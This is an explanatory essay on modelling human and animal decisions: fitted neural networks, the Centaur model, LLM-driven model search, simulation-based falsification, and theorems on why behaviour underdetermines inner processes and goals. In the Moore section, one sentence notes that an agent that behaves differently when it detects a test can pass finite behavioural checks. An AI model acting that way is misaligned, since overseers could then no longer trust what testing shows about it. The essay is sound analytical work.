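When the network has only one unit, a single number describes its whole state. Ji-An and colleagues used the logit, L = log(P(A)/P(B)), which is positive when the network is more likely to choose A and zero when both choices are equally likely. For each possible event, such as choosing A and getting nothing, they plotted the change in L against its current value. This plot, called a phase portrait, completely describes the strategy. They could draw the same plot for classical models and compare the shapes.

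Two simple learners, each choosing between options A and B, show what to look for. One is model-free, with a learning rate of 0.5 and values for A and B that always mirror each other. The other uses a latent-state strategy, which assumes that one option pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, and that they swap with a 5% chance on each trial. Its inverse temperature is 3. Both learners start by choosing A 88% of the time, and then A fails to pay several times in a row.

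| Misses on A in a row | Model-free learner's P(A) | Latent-state learner's P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The model-free and latent-state learners are indistinguishable after one miss on A. With further misses, the model-free learner drifts towards indifference, because a miss only erodes its preference. The latent-state learner comes to prefer B, because for it a miss on A is as informative as a win on B. In a phase portrait, L stops changing after repeated misses at zero for the model-free learner and at a clear preference for the other option for the latent-state learner.

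The one-unit network fitted to one of the monkeys settled at zero, so this monkey's behaviour looked more model-free than Bayesian. An ordinary model comparison could have shown the same thing. But the phase portrait also had features that none of the classical models had. Its lines were curved, so the learning rate depended on how strong the monkey's preference already was.

The two-unit network led to a new equation. In Q-learning, an unrewarded choice pulls the chosen option's value towards zero, but in the network it pulled that value towards the other option's value. If A is worth 0.6 and B 0.2, repeated unrewarded choices of A eventually make a Q-learner prefer B, but only make the network indifferent between them. Ji-An and colleagues added this "drift-to-the-other" rule to a conventional model, which then predicted choices better than models in which values fade towards zero, and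 almost as well as the network.

In the two-stage task, the networks fitted to several rats and mice moved towards indifference between the actions when an action led to the state it rarely leads to and the animal got a reward there. None of the classical models does this. Animals with a stronger effect did better at the task (correlation 0.62), which makes the effect less likely to be a quirk of the fitting. The researchers also used the method on trained artificial agents.

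### Centaur, a model of many experiments

The tiny networks each describe one subject in one task. Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, is a single model for everyone. The team turned 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants into text transcripts, each following one person through a whole session. They used this collection, called Psych-101, to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta.

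They left Llama's own weights alone and trained small additions to them, known as low-rank adapters. Where a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

XW + s × XL₁L₂

where s is a fixed scaling factor and L₁ and L₂ are thin matrices, eight columns wide and eight rows high respectively. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would contain 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together would contain 128,000. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training made one pass through the transcripts, took about five days on a single processor, and counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, not the surrounding instructions.

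On participants held out of training, Centaur's mean negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for task-specific cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the response a person made, compared with about 0.57 for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted responses better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available for comparison.

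The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur. The team fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, which assumes that a new person has the same learning rate and noise as everyone else. Centaur's input included the person's earlier choices, so it could adjust to them. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between people rather than from a better account of how people decide.

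Centaur's predictions of people's choices also helped explain their response times, which it had not been trained on. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is less certain, so Binz and colleagues used each model's uncertainty to predict almost four million response times. Regressions based on Centaur accounted for 87% of the variance, against 77% for the cognitive models and 75% for plain Llama. All three figures include stable differences between participants, so the gaps between the figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

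### Using Centaur to improve a simple model

A model with 70 billion parameters is no easier to understand than the people it predicts, but researchers can use it to find where a simpler model goes wrong. In a technique called scientific regret minimisation, they look for choices that only the large model predicts well, since these are predictable in principle, and try to work out what the choices have in common.

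Binz and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product as good or bad. The team asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to describe what participants were doing. In one of its descriptions, people picked the product with more good ratings and followed the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as an equation, this strategy beat the three from the original study, but its AIC was 181.7, much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

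The researchers then looked at the ten choices with the largest gap between the two models. In these, people had gone for the product with *fewer* good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the team replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average:

weight on each expert = σ × (reliability-based weight) + (1 − σ) × 1

The reliability-based weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most reliable expert to the least. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable like product B. A scores 1 for any value of σ, and B scores 2 − 1.625σ. The tie-break rule always favours B here, but the new model favours A once σ is above about 0.62. The new model's AIC was 71.7, level with Centaur's, and its equation is easy to read.

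This is a good example of prediction leading to a better explanation. The evidence would be stronger if the change had been tested on new participants, because the choices that suggested it were also part of the data used to test it.

### The objection that Centaur explains nothing

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues reject the larger claims for Centaur. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they praise Psych-101 as a resource but make three criticisms of the model. The first is that it has not been given severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail. Predicting most choices in an experiment does not show that a model reproduces the effects psychologists use to tell theories apart.

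The second is that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. In the *Science* news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, O'Grady (2025) wrote that in the group's tests, Centaur could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond and could recall up to 256 digits, while people can usually remember about seven.

Their third criticism would apply even if Centaur passed all such tests. They argue that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it, and that cognitive scientists want to explain it. Bowers compared this to an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time though they work differently.

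Binz and his colleagues have a partial answer to the first point. They had Centaur perform three tasks on its own, which they consider a much stronger test than predicting the next choice, and tried it on experiments outside its training data. The two sides disagree less about explanation than the critique's title suggests. The NOMIS Foundation's announcement, *AI that thinks like us*, presented Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction, but Binz and his colleagues describe turning the model into a unified theory as the next step. Binz also told O'Grady that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments on a computer before recruiting people.

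The digit test seriously undermines the paper's claim that Centaur can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. A researcher who piloted a memory experiment on Centaur would get badly misleading results. The test matters much less for Centaur's use in the product experiment, where the model only had to predict real people's choices in that one task, and the explanation came from the equation the researchers wrote afterwards.

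### Replacing one part of a model at a time

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues used a more systematic method to find what a hand-written model lacks. They collected about 618,000 choices from 862 people in a four-option bandit task with drifting rewards. Then they took the best reinforcement learning model they could find and replaced its parts with neural networks, giving the networks a little more information each time. They fitted each model to 80% of the participants and tested it on a separate 10%.

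| Model | What determines an option's new value | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL | Its old value and the latest reward, by a fixed equation | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | The same two things, by any function | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | The latest reward and a learned memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything in the history | 68.3% |

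The second row is the most surprising. RL-ANN could have learned any way of combining the old value with the reward, yet it hardly improved on the standard equation, and the function it learned was nearly a straight line, much like the original. Changing the shape of the update would therefore have helped little. The standard model was limited mainly by what it could remember. The tiny networks support this, since they needed 5 to 20 units to predict people best, which is more than one value per option.

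Memory-ANN matched the unrestricted network while keeping a structure people can follow. It still handles rewards and past actions in separate modules and adds the results. But it converts the latest reward directly into a value instead of correcting an old value by a prediction error, and its memory determines how sensitive that conversion is. This sensitivity also predicted how quickly people responded, although response times weren't used to fit the model.

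The difference shows in how people react to rising rewards. Suppose an option pays 40 and then 60 in one case, and 80 and then 60 in another. A Q-learner that starts at 50 with a learning rate of 0.5 values the option at 52.5 in the first case and 62.5 in the second, so it is more likely to choose the option again after the fall. People were more likely to choose it again after the rise. When the models made their own choices, Context-ANN and Memory-ANN reproduced this human pattern, while Best RL and RL-ANN showed the opposite.

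Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to all participants, which raises a problem similar to the one with Centaur's comparison. A network with memory can detect what kind of person it is predicting. Their additional analyses suggest that this doesn't explain the main results, but they accept that some of their conclusions may still mix differences between people with changes within each person.

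### Searching for equations automatically

Language models can also write the candidate equations. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, a system in which a language model proposes cognitive models as short computer programs. DisCo fits each program to the first half of every participant's choices and calculates its BIC on the second half. The best programs go back to the language model as examples for the next round.

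DisCo adds two filters to a search for the best score. The Validator rejects programs that break the logic of the task, for example by using the choice they are supposed to predict or an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The Cleaner identifies parameters that are strongly correlated with each other or barely differ between people, and prompts the language model to remove them by simplifying the program. The Cleaner's check is weaker than parameter recovery, because two parameters can be uncorrelated and still be poorly estimated.

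Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on a two-step planning task, a reversal learning task and a word recognition task. The table gives the mean BIC for held-out participants.

| Task | Standard model | DisCo, starting from the standard model | DisCo, starting from a minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

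The standard model of the learning task has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, whereas the best model from DisCo has a single rate and lets the values of unchosen options fade. The DisCo model therefore makes a new, testable prediction that the longer people have ignored an option, the slower they should be to return to it after a reversal makes it the good one. Prior knowledge still helped in the planning task, where searches that began with an established model did much better than those that began with almost nothing.

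In planning searches that started from a model-free learner, switching off both filters lowered the mean BIC from 221 to 158, a large apparent improvement. However, the results varied widely between runs, and some of the accepted programs broke the rules. About 18% gave different answers to the same input, and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. A program that uses the choice it is predicting can give every choice a probability close to 1, and testing on held-out data doesn't prevent this, because those data also contain the choices.

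The fitted parameters also became harder to believe without the Validator. In example runs with it on, people with a higher IQ had a higher weight on planning and chose less randomly, in line with earlier research. In one run without it, the link between IQ and randomness reversed, and the planning weight was no longer related to IQ or age. That run had a BIC of 173, so ranking by BIC alone would have put it ahead of every valid example.

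## The case for requiring models to reproduce behaviour when run

A program that takes the choice it is predicting as an input can't perform the task itself, because that choice doesn't exist until the program makes it. Some modellers go further and require any cognitive model to produce the agent's characteristic behaviour when run on its own. They reject a model that can't do this, however well it predicts.

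Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) argue in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* that models should be required to reproduce behaviour when run. They compare some successful models to a weather forecast that tomorrow will be like today. The forecast beats chance because weather changes slowly, but it doesn't explain why weather changes. Without new observations, it would predict the same weather forever.

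### A rule that predicts well without learning

Suppose that two slot machines pay out on 80% and 20% of plays, and that the odds swap halfway through a session of 100 trials. A learner repeats its last choice on 90 of the trials. The rule "repeat the last choice with probability 0.9" then predicts 90% of the choices correctly, with a mean NLL of

−(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Guessing scores 0.69, so the rule has a pseudo-R² of 0.53, which looks respectable.

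When the rule runs alone, it picks its first machine at random and then switches machines every ten trials on average, regardless of reward. Across many runs it therefore chooses the better machine half the time, both before and after the reversal. The learner might choose the better machine on 80% of trials once it has adjusted. The rule predicted well only because it copied the learner's last choice, and rewards had already led the learner towards the better machine.

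Palminteri and colleagues showed that such a rule can win a model comparison. They simulated a Q-learner with noisy values in a task that reversed after 15 trials, then fitted two simple models to its choices. The repetition rule, which ignores reward, had a higher likelihood than win-stay, lose-shift, which uses it. When they ran the repetition rule on its own, it did not follow the reversal at all.

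Flexible models can predict choices fairly well from past choices alone. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, trained neural networks and a Llama model on the choices of simulated learners in a four-option bandit task. In one condition, the learners chose by learned value and had no built-in tendency to repeat choices. Llama's negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.39 when its input included the rewards and 0.48 when it was trained without them, compared with 1.39 for guessing.

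Xie then gave the models each learner's real choices paired with another learner's rewards. This swap raised the NLL of the process that had generated the choices by 2.07, but raised the NLL of the Llama model trained with rewards by only 0.19. An accurate predictor can therefore depend on reward far less than the agent it predicts.

### Rejecting a model by simulation

Because BIC and similar scores only rank the candidate models, Palminteri and colleagues want an absolute test as well. The researcher chooses a behavioural effect that the task was designed to produce, fits the models, and simulates each one with its best-fitting parameters. Ideally, a model is falsified if its simulated data both lack the effect and differ significantly from the real data. The candidates should include at least one model that can produce the effect and one that can't.

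In one of their examples, people saw a sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns and judged which of two categories it came from. Two models each explained the variability in people's answers with a single noise parameter, one in the final response and the other in the inference from the patterns. The second model predicted choices better. Simulations showed that this was because its choices became more variable as sequences got longer, as people's did, while the first model's choices were equally variable for short and long sequences.

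Palminteri and colleagues consider the rejection of the response-noise model final, but accept that a later experiment could reveal an effect that the other model can't produce.

They also surveyed about 300 papers from leading journals and found that up to 82% of the modelling studies reported no simulations. They don't require a test against a behavioural effect in every case. Researchers asking whether people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones, for example, may not yet know how this would affect behaviour. Recovery tests and held-out prediction can then be enough.

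### Measuring behavioural fit

The first step is to choose the signatures, the patterns the model has to reproduce. A useful signature differs between the candidate models. In Wilson and Collins' bandit simulations, for example, the tendency to stay after a win and shift after a loss varied widely from model to model.

Researchers then need to know how much a simulated signature can differ from the real one by chance. In a posterior predictive check, they simulate the experiment many times, each time drawing parameter values in proportion to their probability given the data. They calculate the signature in each simulation and see where the real value falls among the simulated ones.

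The repetition rule shows why the number of runs matters. Over the last 40 trials, it chooses the better machine 50% of the time on average. Its long streaks make single runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and roughly one run in ten reaches 80% by luck. One learner who reaches 80% is therefore weak evidence against the rule. The average of 32 runs has a standard deviation of only 4 points, so a group of 32 learners averaging 80% would be enough to reject it.

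Researchers can also rerun a study's original statistics on simulated data. *A Reduced Self-Positive Belief Underpins Greater Sensitivity to Negative Evaluation* describes this check for a task in which people with different levels of social anxiety learned about personas who liked or disliked them. The researchers simulated 100 experiments with 1,000 participants each. Their belief-updating model reproduced almost all of the published effects in more than 95% of these experiments. Even a small effect is easy to detect with samples that large, so researchers also need to compare effect sizes.

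Averages can hide a mismatch too. If half of a group plans in the two-step task and the other half learns without planning (model-free learning), a model in which everyone mixes the two equally matches the group's average but describes none of its members. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* therefore compares whole distributions, and reports that Centaur's runs on this task included purely model-free learning, pure planning and mixtures of the two, as people's did.

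### Running Centaur on its own

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on three tasks, both when predicting people's choices and when running alone. When it ran alone, they sampled each choice from the probabilities it gave to the options.

The first task had two machines that paid out on 80% and 20% of plays, and these rates swapped at trial 50. Each model played it 32 times with different random seeds. The second was the horizon task, in which people make four instructed choices between two machines and then either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six free choices, because they have time to use what they learn. The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, form or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur's training data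 included the horizon task and a reversal task similar to the first task, but not card sorting.

| Task | Choices to predict | Centaur's predictions | Centaur run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | A simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner's | Better than plain Llama's | Weak and variable reversal; plain Llama was closer to the learner |
| Horizon | Those of 6 held-out people | About as good as a fitted Rescorla-Wagner model's | No horizon effect, and no human-like rise in good choices |
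| Card sorting | Those of 75 held-out people | Worse than a task-specific learning model's | Less accurate than people, with many more errors |

The gap between predicting choices and generating them is largest in the reversal task. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the first machine after it had stopped being the better one, and in others it chose each machine about half the time throughout.

But the reversal data came from a simulated learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 2.5, so the result doesn't measure how far Centaur is from human behaviour. It is still a bad sign, because people usually reverse their choices within several trials of such a switch. The other two tasks used human data and support the criticism more directly.

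*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) later found that Minitaur, a smaller model fine-tuned on the same experiments as Centaur, also performed poorly at card sorting. In this task, a perseveration error means sticking with a wrong rule after negative feedback, and a set-loss error means abandoning the right rule after positive feedback.

| Player | NLL on human choices | Accuracy when run alone | Perseveration errors | Set-loss errors |
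|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | n/a | 50.0% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Task-specific learning model | 0.84 | 48.9% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| Minitaur | 1.34 | 28.2% | 21.9% | 14.6% |
| Random guessing | 1.39 | 25.0% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

Random guessing produced fewer perseveration errors than Minitaur because a guesser rarely does the same thing for long. A low rate of these errors indicates flexible learning only if accuracy is also high.

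The rule that turns probabilities into choices also affects the result. In another of Hou's tasks, a bandit whose better option changed over time, Minitaur picked the same option on all 800 trials. The probability it gave that option ranged from 0.56 to 0.93, but the test always took the more likely option. Sampling from the probabilities would have produced some switches. In the horizon task, taking the more likely option instead of sampling raised Minitaur's share of good choices from 71% to 84%. Namazova and colleagues sampled Centaur's choices, so the choice rule can't explain the runs in which Centaur failed to reverse.

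### Scoring language-model agents against human behaviour

Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, used models of human behaviour to judge how human-like other agents are. They built interactive versions of 25 psychology experiments and trained a separate recurrent network on human choices in each. They then used a simple program called mini-psych-agent to run GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash on the tasks with one of five memory designs, ranging from no memory to a full record of the session.

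An agent that makes its own choices soon has a history that no person in the data had. The network can still estimate how likely a person with that history would be to make each of the agent's choices. The agent's score is the average log of these probabilities, rescaled so that random choice gets 0 and held-out people get 1. Memory raised the score from 0.66 to 0.89 on average.

However, this score rewards predictable behaviour. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. An agent that does the same has an average log probability of −0.61, but one that always chooses A gets −0.36, which is better. In general,

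expected score = −(randomness of the agent's choices) − (divergence from the human probabilities)

The randomness term is the entropy of the agent's choices. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 for the agent that matches people and 0.36 for the one that always chooses A.

The problem appeared in the N-back task, where players judge whether a letter matches one shown a set number of steps earlier. Answering "no match" every time got a human-likeness score of −0.25, while held-out people scored −0.46. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "no match" 96% of the time and was no more accurate than chance. Giving it a full record of the session raised its accuracy to 77.5%, after correcting for the imbalance between matches and non-matches, but lowered its human-likeness score.

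Cao and colleagues could estimate the divergence for DeepSeek and Qwen. For three of the four designs with memory, 76% to 95% of the improvement in score came from more predictable choices.

The researchers also compared whole runs. In a two-stage task, GPT-5.6 Luna with full memory scored 1.25, higher than people, but it repeated its first choice on 96% of rounds. The human-trained network, running alone, repeated its first choice on about half. In a task where players pump up a balloon for points and lose them if it bursts, people attempted about 37 pumps per balloon, while the agents averaged between 1.5 and 5.3. Across nine tasks, 53% of behavioural features fell within the network's normal range without memory, and between 34% and 47% did with it. Memory improved the likelihood score but made whole runs less human-like by this measure.

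### When small errors build up

Researchers who judge models by prediction can reply that running a model alone is an unfair test, because a small flaw can ruin the simulation even when the model is right about almost every ordinary decision. Suppose a model behaves just like a person in familiar situations, but on each trial has a 2% chance of making an odd choice that takes it into a situation missing from its training data. If it can't recover, only 36% of its runs will still look human after 50 trials.

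Cao and colleagues found that the two tests put agents in different situations. When they made DeepSeek and Qwen agents follow a simulated human history, the agents would have chosen differently on 43% to 53% of decisions. In half of the comparisons, the best-scoring memory design also changed when the agents made their own choices.

But errors don't always build up this badly. Cao and colleagues trained their human-behaviour networks only to predict the next choice from real histories, just as Centaur's developers did. When they ran these networks alone, they found behaviour consistent with that of held-out people on all 14 features they could compare, including how often the networks switched after a loss. Those features came from only three tasks, and each network had learned a single task. Even so, training on next-choice prediction can't by itself explain Centaur's failure to reverse.

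### Choosing the signatures

Researchers also have to choose which signatures to test, and their choice can affect whether a model passes. Centaur's developers had run it on the horizon task, and it passed their checks. It earned an average reward of 54.1, against 52.8 for people, which was within the 3-point margin they allowed. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. It failed when Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better machine on each trial and whether this depended on the horizon. Average reward is a weak test here because a player who chooses fairly well throughout can earn as much as one who explores first and improves later.

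It is sometimes possible to see that a model lacks a behavioural pattern without having it generate its own sequence of choices. In Hou's data, people chose the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six free choices than when they had one. Hou gave eight models the same histories, and none of them predicted a change of more than 3 points. These models included Minitaur, whose overall negative log-likelihood of 0.41 was almost as good as the 0.40 of a Rescorla-Wagner model fitted to people.

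Different signatures can also favour different models. Palminteri and colleagues fitted two more models to choices from their noisy Q-learner. Ordinary Q-learning reproduced the change in choices around the reversal, while a model based on a weighted average of recent choices did not. The averaging model still had the higher likelihood, because successive choices depended on each other in a way that ordinary Q-learning did not capture. A researcher who checked only the reversal would have missed this dependence.

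A wrong model can also reproduce behaviour when run. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps no running values, yet it chooses the better of the 80:20 machines 80% of the time and returns to that rate one trial after a reversal. It therefore matches the learner in the repetition example on the share of good choices. It fails on a second signature, because it repeats its last choice on only 68% of trials, compared with the learner's 90%. But a model that combined values with a tendency to repeat choices could match both figures, even if the learner worked in some other way.

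The repetition rule is easy to reject because it ignores reward whatever its repetition probability is. But a more flexible model that fails at its best-fitting parameters might still produce the effect at other values, so researchers need to simulate a wide range of values before they reject the whole model.

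## The case that behaviour cannot settle the inner process

Sceptics argue that when a wrong model has passed every behavioural test researchers have tried, there is often no further test that would expose it. In their view, behaviour leaves open how an agent decides, and even what it is trying to achieve. Some of their arguments are theorems with exact conditions. Others are warnings about what people tend to conclude from a good fit, and their strength depends on the evidence in each case.

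### Experiments on a sealed machine

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore proved one of the earliest theorems of this kind. He imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and record its outputs but can't look inside. The machine has a finite number of internal states. Each state shows a particular output, and the current state and the button pressed determine the next state. Moore proved that after any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same record, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

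Two programs can follow different rules and still be indistinguishable over their first 1,000 plays of the slot machines. One might always follow win-stay, lose-shift, while the other follows it for 1,000 plays and then always chooses A. A record of 1,100 plays would separate them, but it would not reveal a program that changes its rule after 2,000. The same reasoning applies to an agent that behaves differently when it detects a test.

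Other differences stay hidden however long the experiment lasts. Suppose two of a machine's states show the same output and lead to the same outputs after every possible sequence of presses. A smaller machine that merges the two states will always behave the same way as the original. So the experimenter can at best identify the smallest machine that behaves like the real one.

Moore also showed that a long enough experiment identifies the smallest equivalent machine if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states and the machine can get from any state to any other. The limit has to come from outside the record, for example from knowing how much memory a program has. Cognitive modellers make a similar assumption, usually without comment, when they fit a model whose learning rule stays the same throughout the session.

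### Trading representation against process

Psychologists faced a related problem in the 1970s, when they debated whether a person picturing an object stores something spatial, like an array of dots, or abstract statements about the object. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between the two views. Behaviour depends on both the representation and the processes that work on it, so a theorist can change the representation and adjust the processes so that the predicted behaviour stays the same.

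People take longer to recognise a letter the further it is turned from upright. On the picture theory, the mind turns the image in small steps, and a bigger turn needs more steps. A theory based on statements predicts the same delay if the mind stores the letter's tilt as a number and changes it by a few degrees at a time. More generally, if every picture has its own matching set of statements, a theory based on statements can imitate any operation on pictures by translating the statements into a picture, carrying out the operation, and translating the result back.

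Anderson built a deliberately crude picture theory to show how hard such theories are to refute. In it, the memory of a chess position consists of several incomplete pictures of parts of the board, with strings of words attached. Critics of picture theories had pointed out that people can call up an image from a phrase like "my living room" without searching through a stack of pictures. The attached words explain this.

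He accepted that considerations of parsimony and efficiency might show whether the mind has separate codes for words and images or a single code for both. But he concluded that only decisive physiological data could establish whether a representation is pictorial.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions and that his argument contained five fallacies. Anderson answered Hayes-Roth and another critic, Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

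Translating takes time, so a mind that used the translation recipe should respond more slowly than one that worked on pictures directly. A defender can assume that translation is instantaneous, but this is a new claim about the mind, and other experiments can test it. The recipe therefore protects a theory of representation only while the theorist can choose any process to go with it. A fitted cognitive model specifies both the representation and the process in advance, so its predictions can fail.

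Sometimes one model can imitate another without such extra assumptions. Ostwald and colleagues proved that a Bayesian learner and a prediction-error learner are equivalent in their bandit task. The two learners store different things, but only evidence other than the choices could show which one a player resembles.

### Splitting an agent into a planner and a reward

Behaviour may also fail to reveal what an agent wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer an agent's goal from its actions. They represent the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and look for the function that best explains the behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent picks the best action, with at most some random error. People also make systematic errors, so it would be useful to infer the goal and the errors together.

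Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone is not enough for this. They described an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy π, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer must infer p and the reward function R from the agent's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so more data can't help.

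An agent that always goes left shows the difficulty. At least three planner-reward pairs produce this behaviour.

| Reading of the agent | Reward for left / right | Planner | How to help the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to go left | 1 / 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Let it go left |
| It wants to go right but gets everything backwards | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Send it right |
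| It follows a fixed rule and wants nothing | 0 / 0 | Goes left whatever the reward is | Nothing makes a difference |

All three pairs predict every action correctly, so they score equally on any measure of predictive accuracy or behavioural fit. But they have completely different implications for what would be good for the agent.

The general theorem is that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. This is easy to prove, because a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs a given policy will map any reward function to that policy.

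This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the possible damage by regret, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy followed, both judged by the true reward function. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, they showed that whatever policy a helper follows, under some reward function its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

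Suppose the helper makes a single choice between left and right, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The worst mistake is to take an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a regret of 2. A helper who always picks left risks this. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no other strategy does better, even though the helper has watched everything the agent did.

### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

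Results like this are known as no-free-lunch theorems, which show that a learner can't succeed without assumptions about the problem. The usual remedy is to favour simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that remedy by measuring each pair's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it.

Any pair that explains the behaviour also contains the policy, because anyone can run the planner on the reward and read off the result. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But the three readings of the always-left agent work for any policy, however complicated, and they add very little to it:

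- a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else;
- the second pair with both the planner and the reward reversed.

All three explanations are therefore within a small constant of the simplest possible one. The reversal also applies to the pair the observer hoped to find. If a person has the reward R and the planner p, then the reward −R and a planner that flips the reward's sign before applying p produce the same behaviour. The reversed description is only slightly longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's goals from their exact opposites.

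A small constant can still matter, because a typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of length. Suppose the intended pair is the shortest way to write down the policy and the fixed-rule pair needs 20 more bits. The intended pair would then have about a million times the prior weight of the fixed-rule pair. Only the reversed pair, which might need only a few extra bits, would remain a serious alternative.

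Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs also requires the intended pair to be much more complex than the minimum. If the policy took 1,000 bits, the fixed-rule pair 1,020 and the intended pair 1,100, the prior would give the fixed-rule pair overwhelmingly more weight. They state this premise as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. A reasonable account of a person has to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds. Choosing one account therefore seems to add information that is not in the behaviour.

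So it has been proved that the rival pairs exist and that they are close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. The language has to be reasonable because someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of complexity, such as penalising running time as well as length, or penalising only the planner or only the reward, and found that none of them ruled out degenerate pairs.

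One proposal is to add "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about what somebody else wants.

An observer could also look inside the agent. In one example, Alice holds a full house at poker and decides to call. She may want to win Bob's money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confident play that he has an even better hand. Her call is consistent with both explanations. An observer who could see the steps of her decision procedure could tell which is true, provided they knew what each variable in it stood for.

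### What an observer can learn about a known type of agent

An observer can infer much more about an agent's reward if they can assume that the agent always acts optimally. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why an optimal agent's reward can still be ambiguous. One is the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it doesn't matter which set is correct. The other is that the experiment was uninformative, which observing the agent in new environments can fix.

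Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square X, and the route passes through square Y. The agent may care only about X, or it may also like Y. An observer can find out which by putting it in a maze where the two squares lie in different directions. By varying the distances to the squares, they can also learn how much the agent values one relative to the other.

An experimenter who can set all the transitions can learn the whole reward function, up to the choice of units. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states through direct comparisons. It then gives the agent a choice between staying in a state for ever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst. Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best 1, and the state being tested 0.7. The agent turns down a 50% chance of the best state and accepts a 75% chance, so the state's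 value must be between 0.5 and 0.75. It then turns down a 62.5% chance, which narrows the range to between 0.625 and 0.75. Each round halves the range, so ten rounds give the value to within a thousandth. The method tests all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

A single environment can be much less informative. Amin and Singh simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried many single mazes and several settings of a standard method. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the largest error averaged more than 5.

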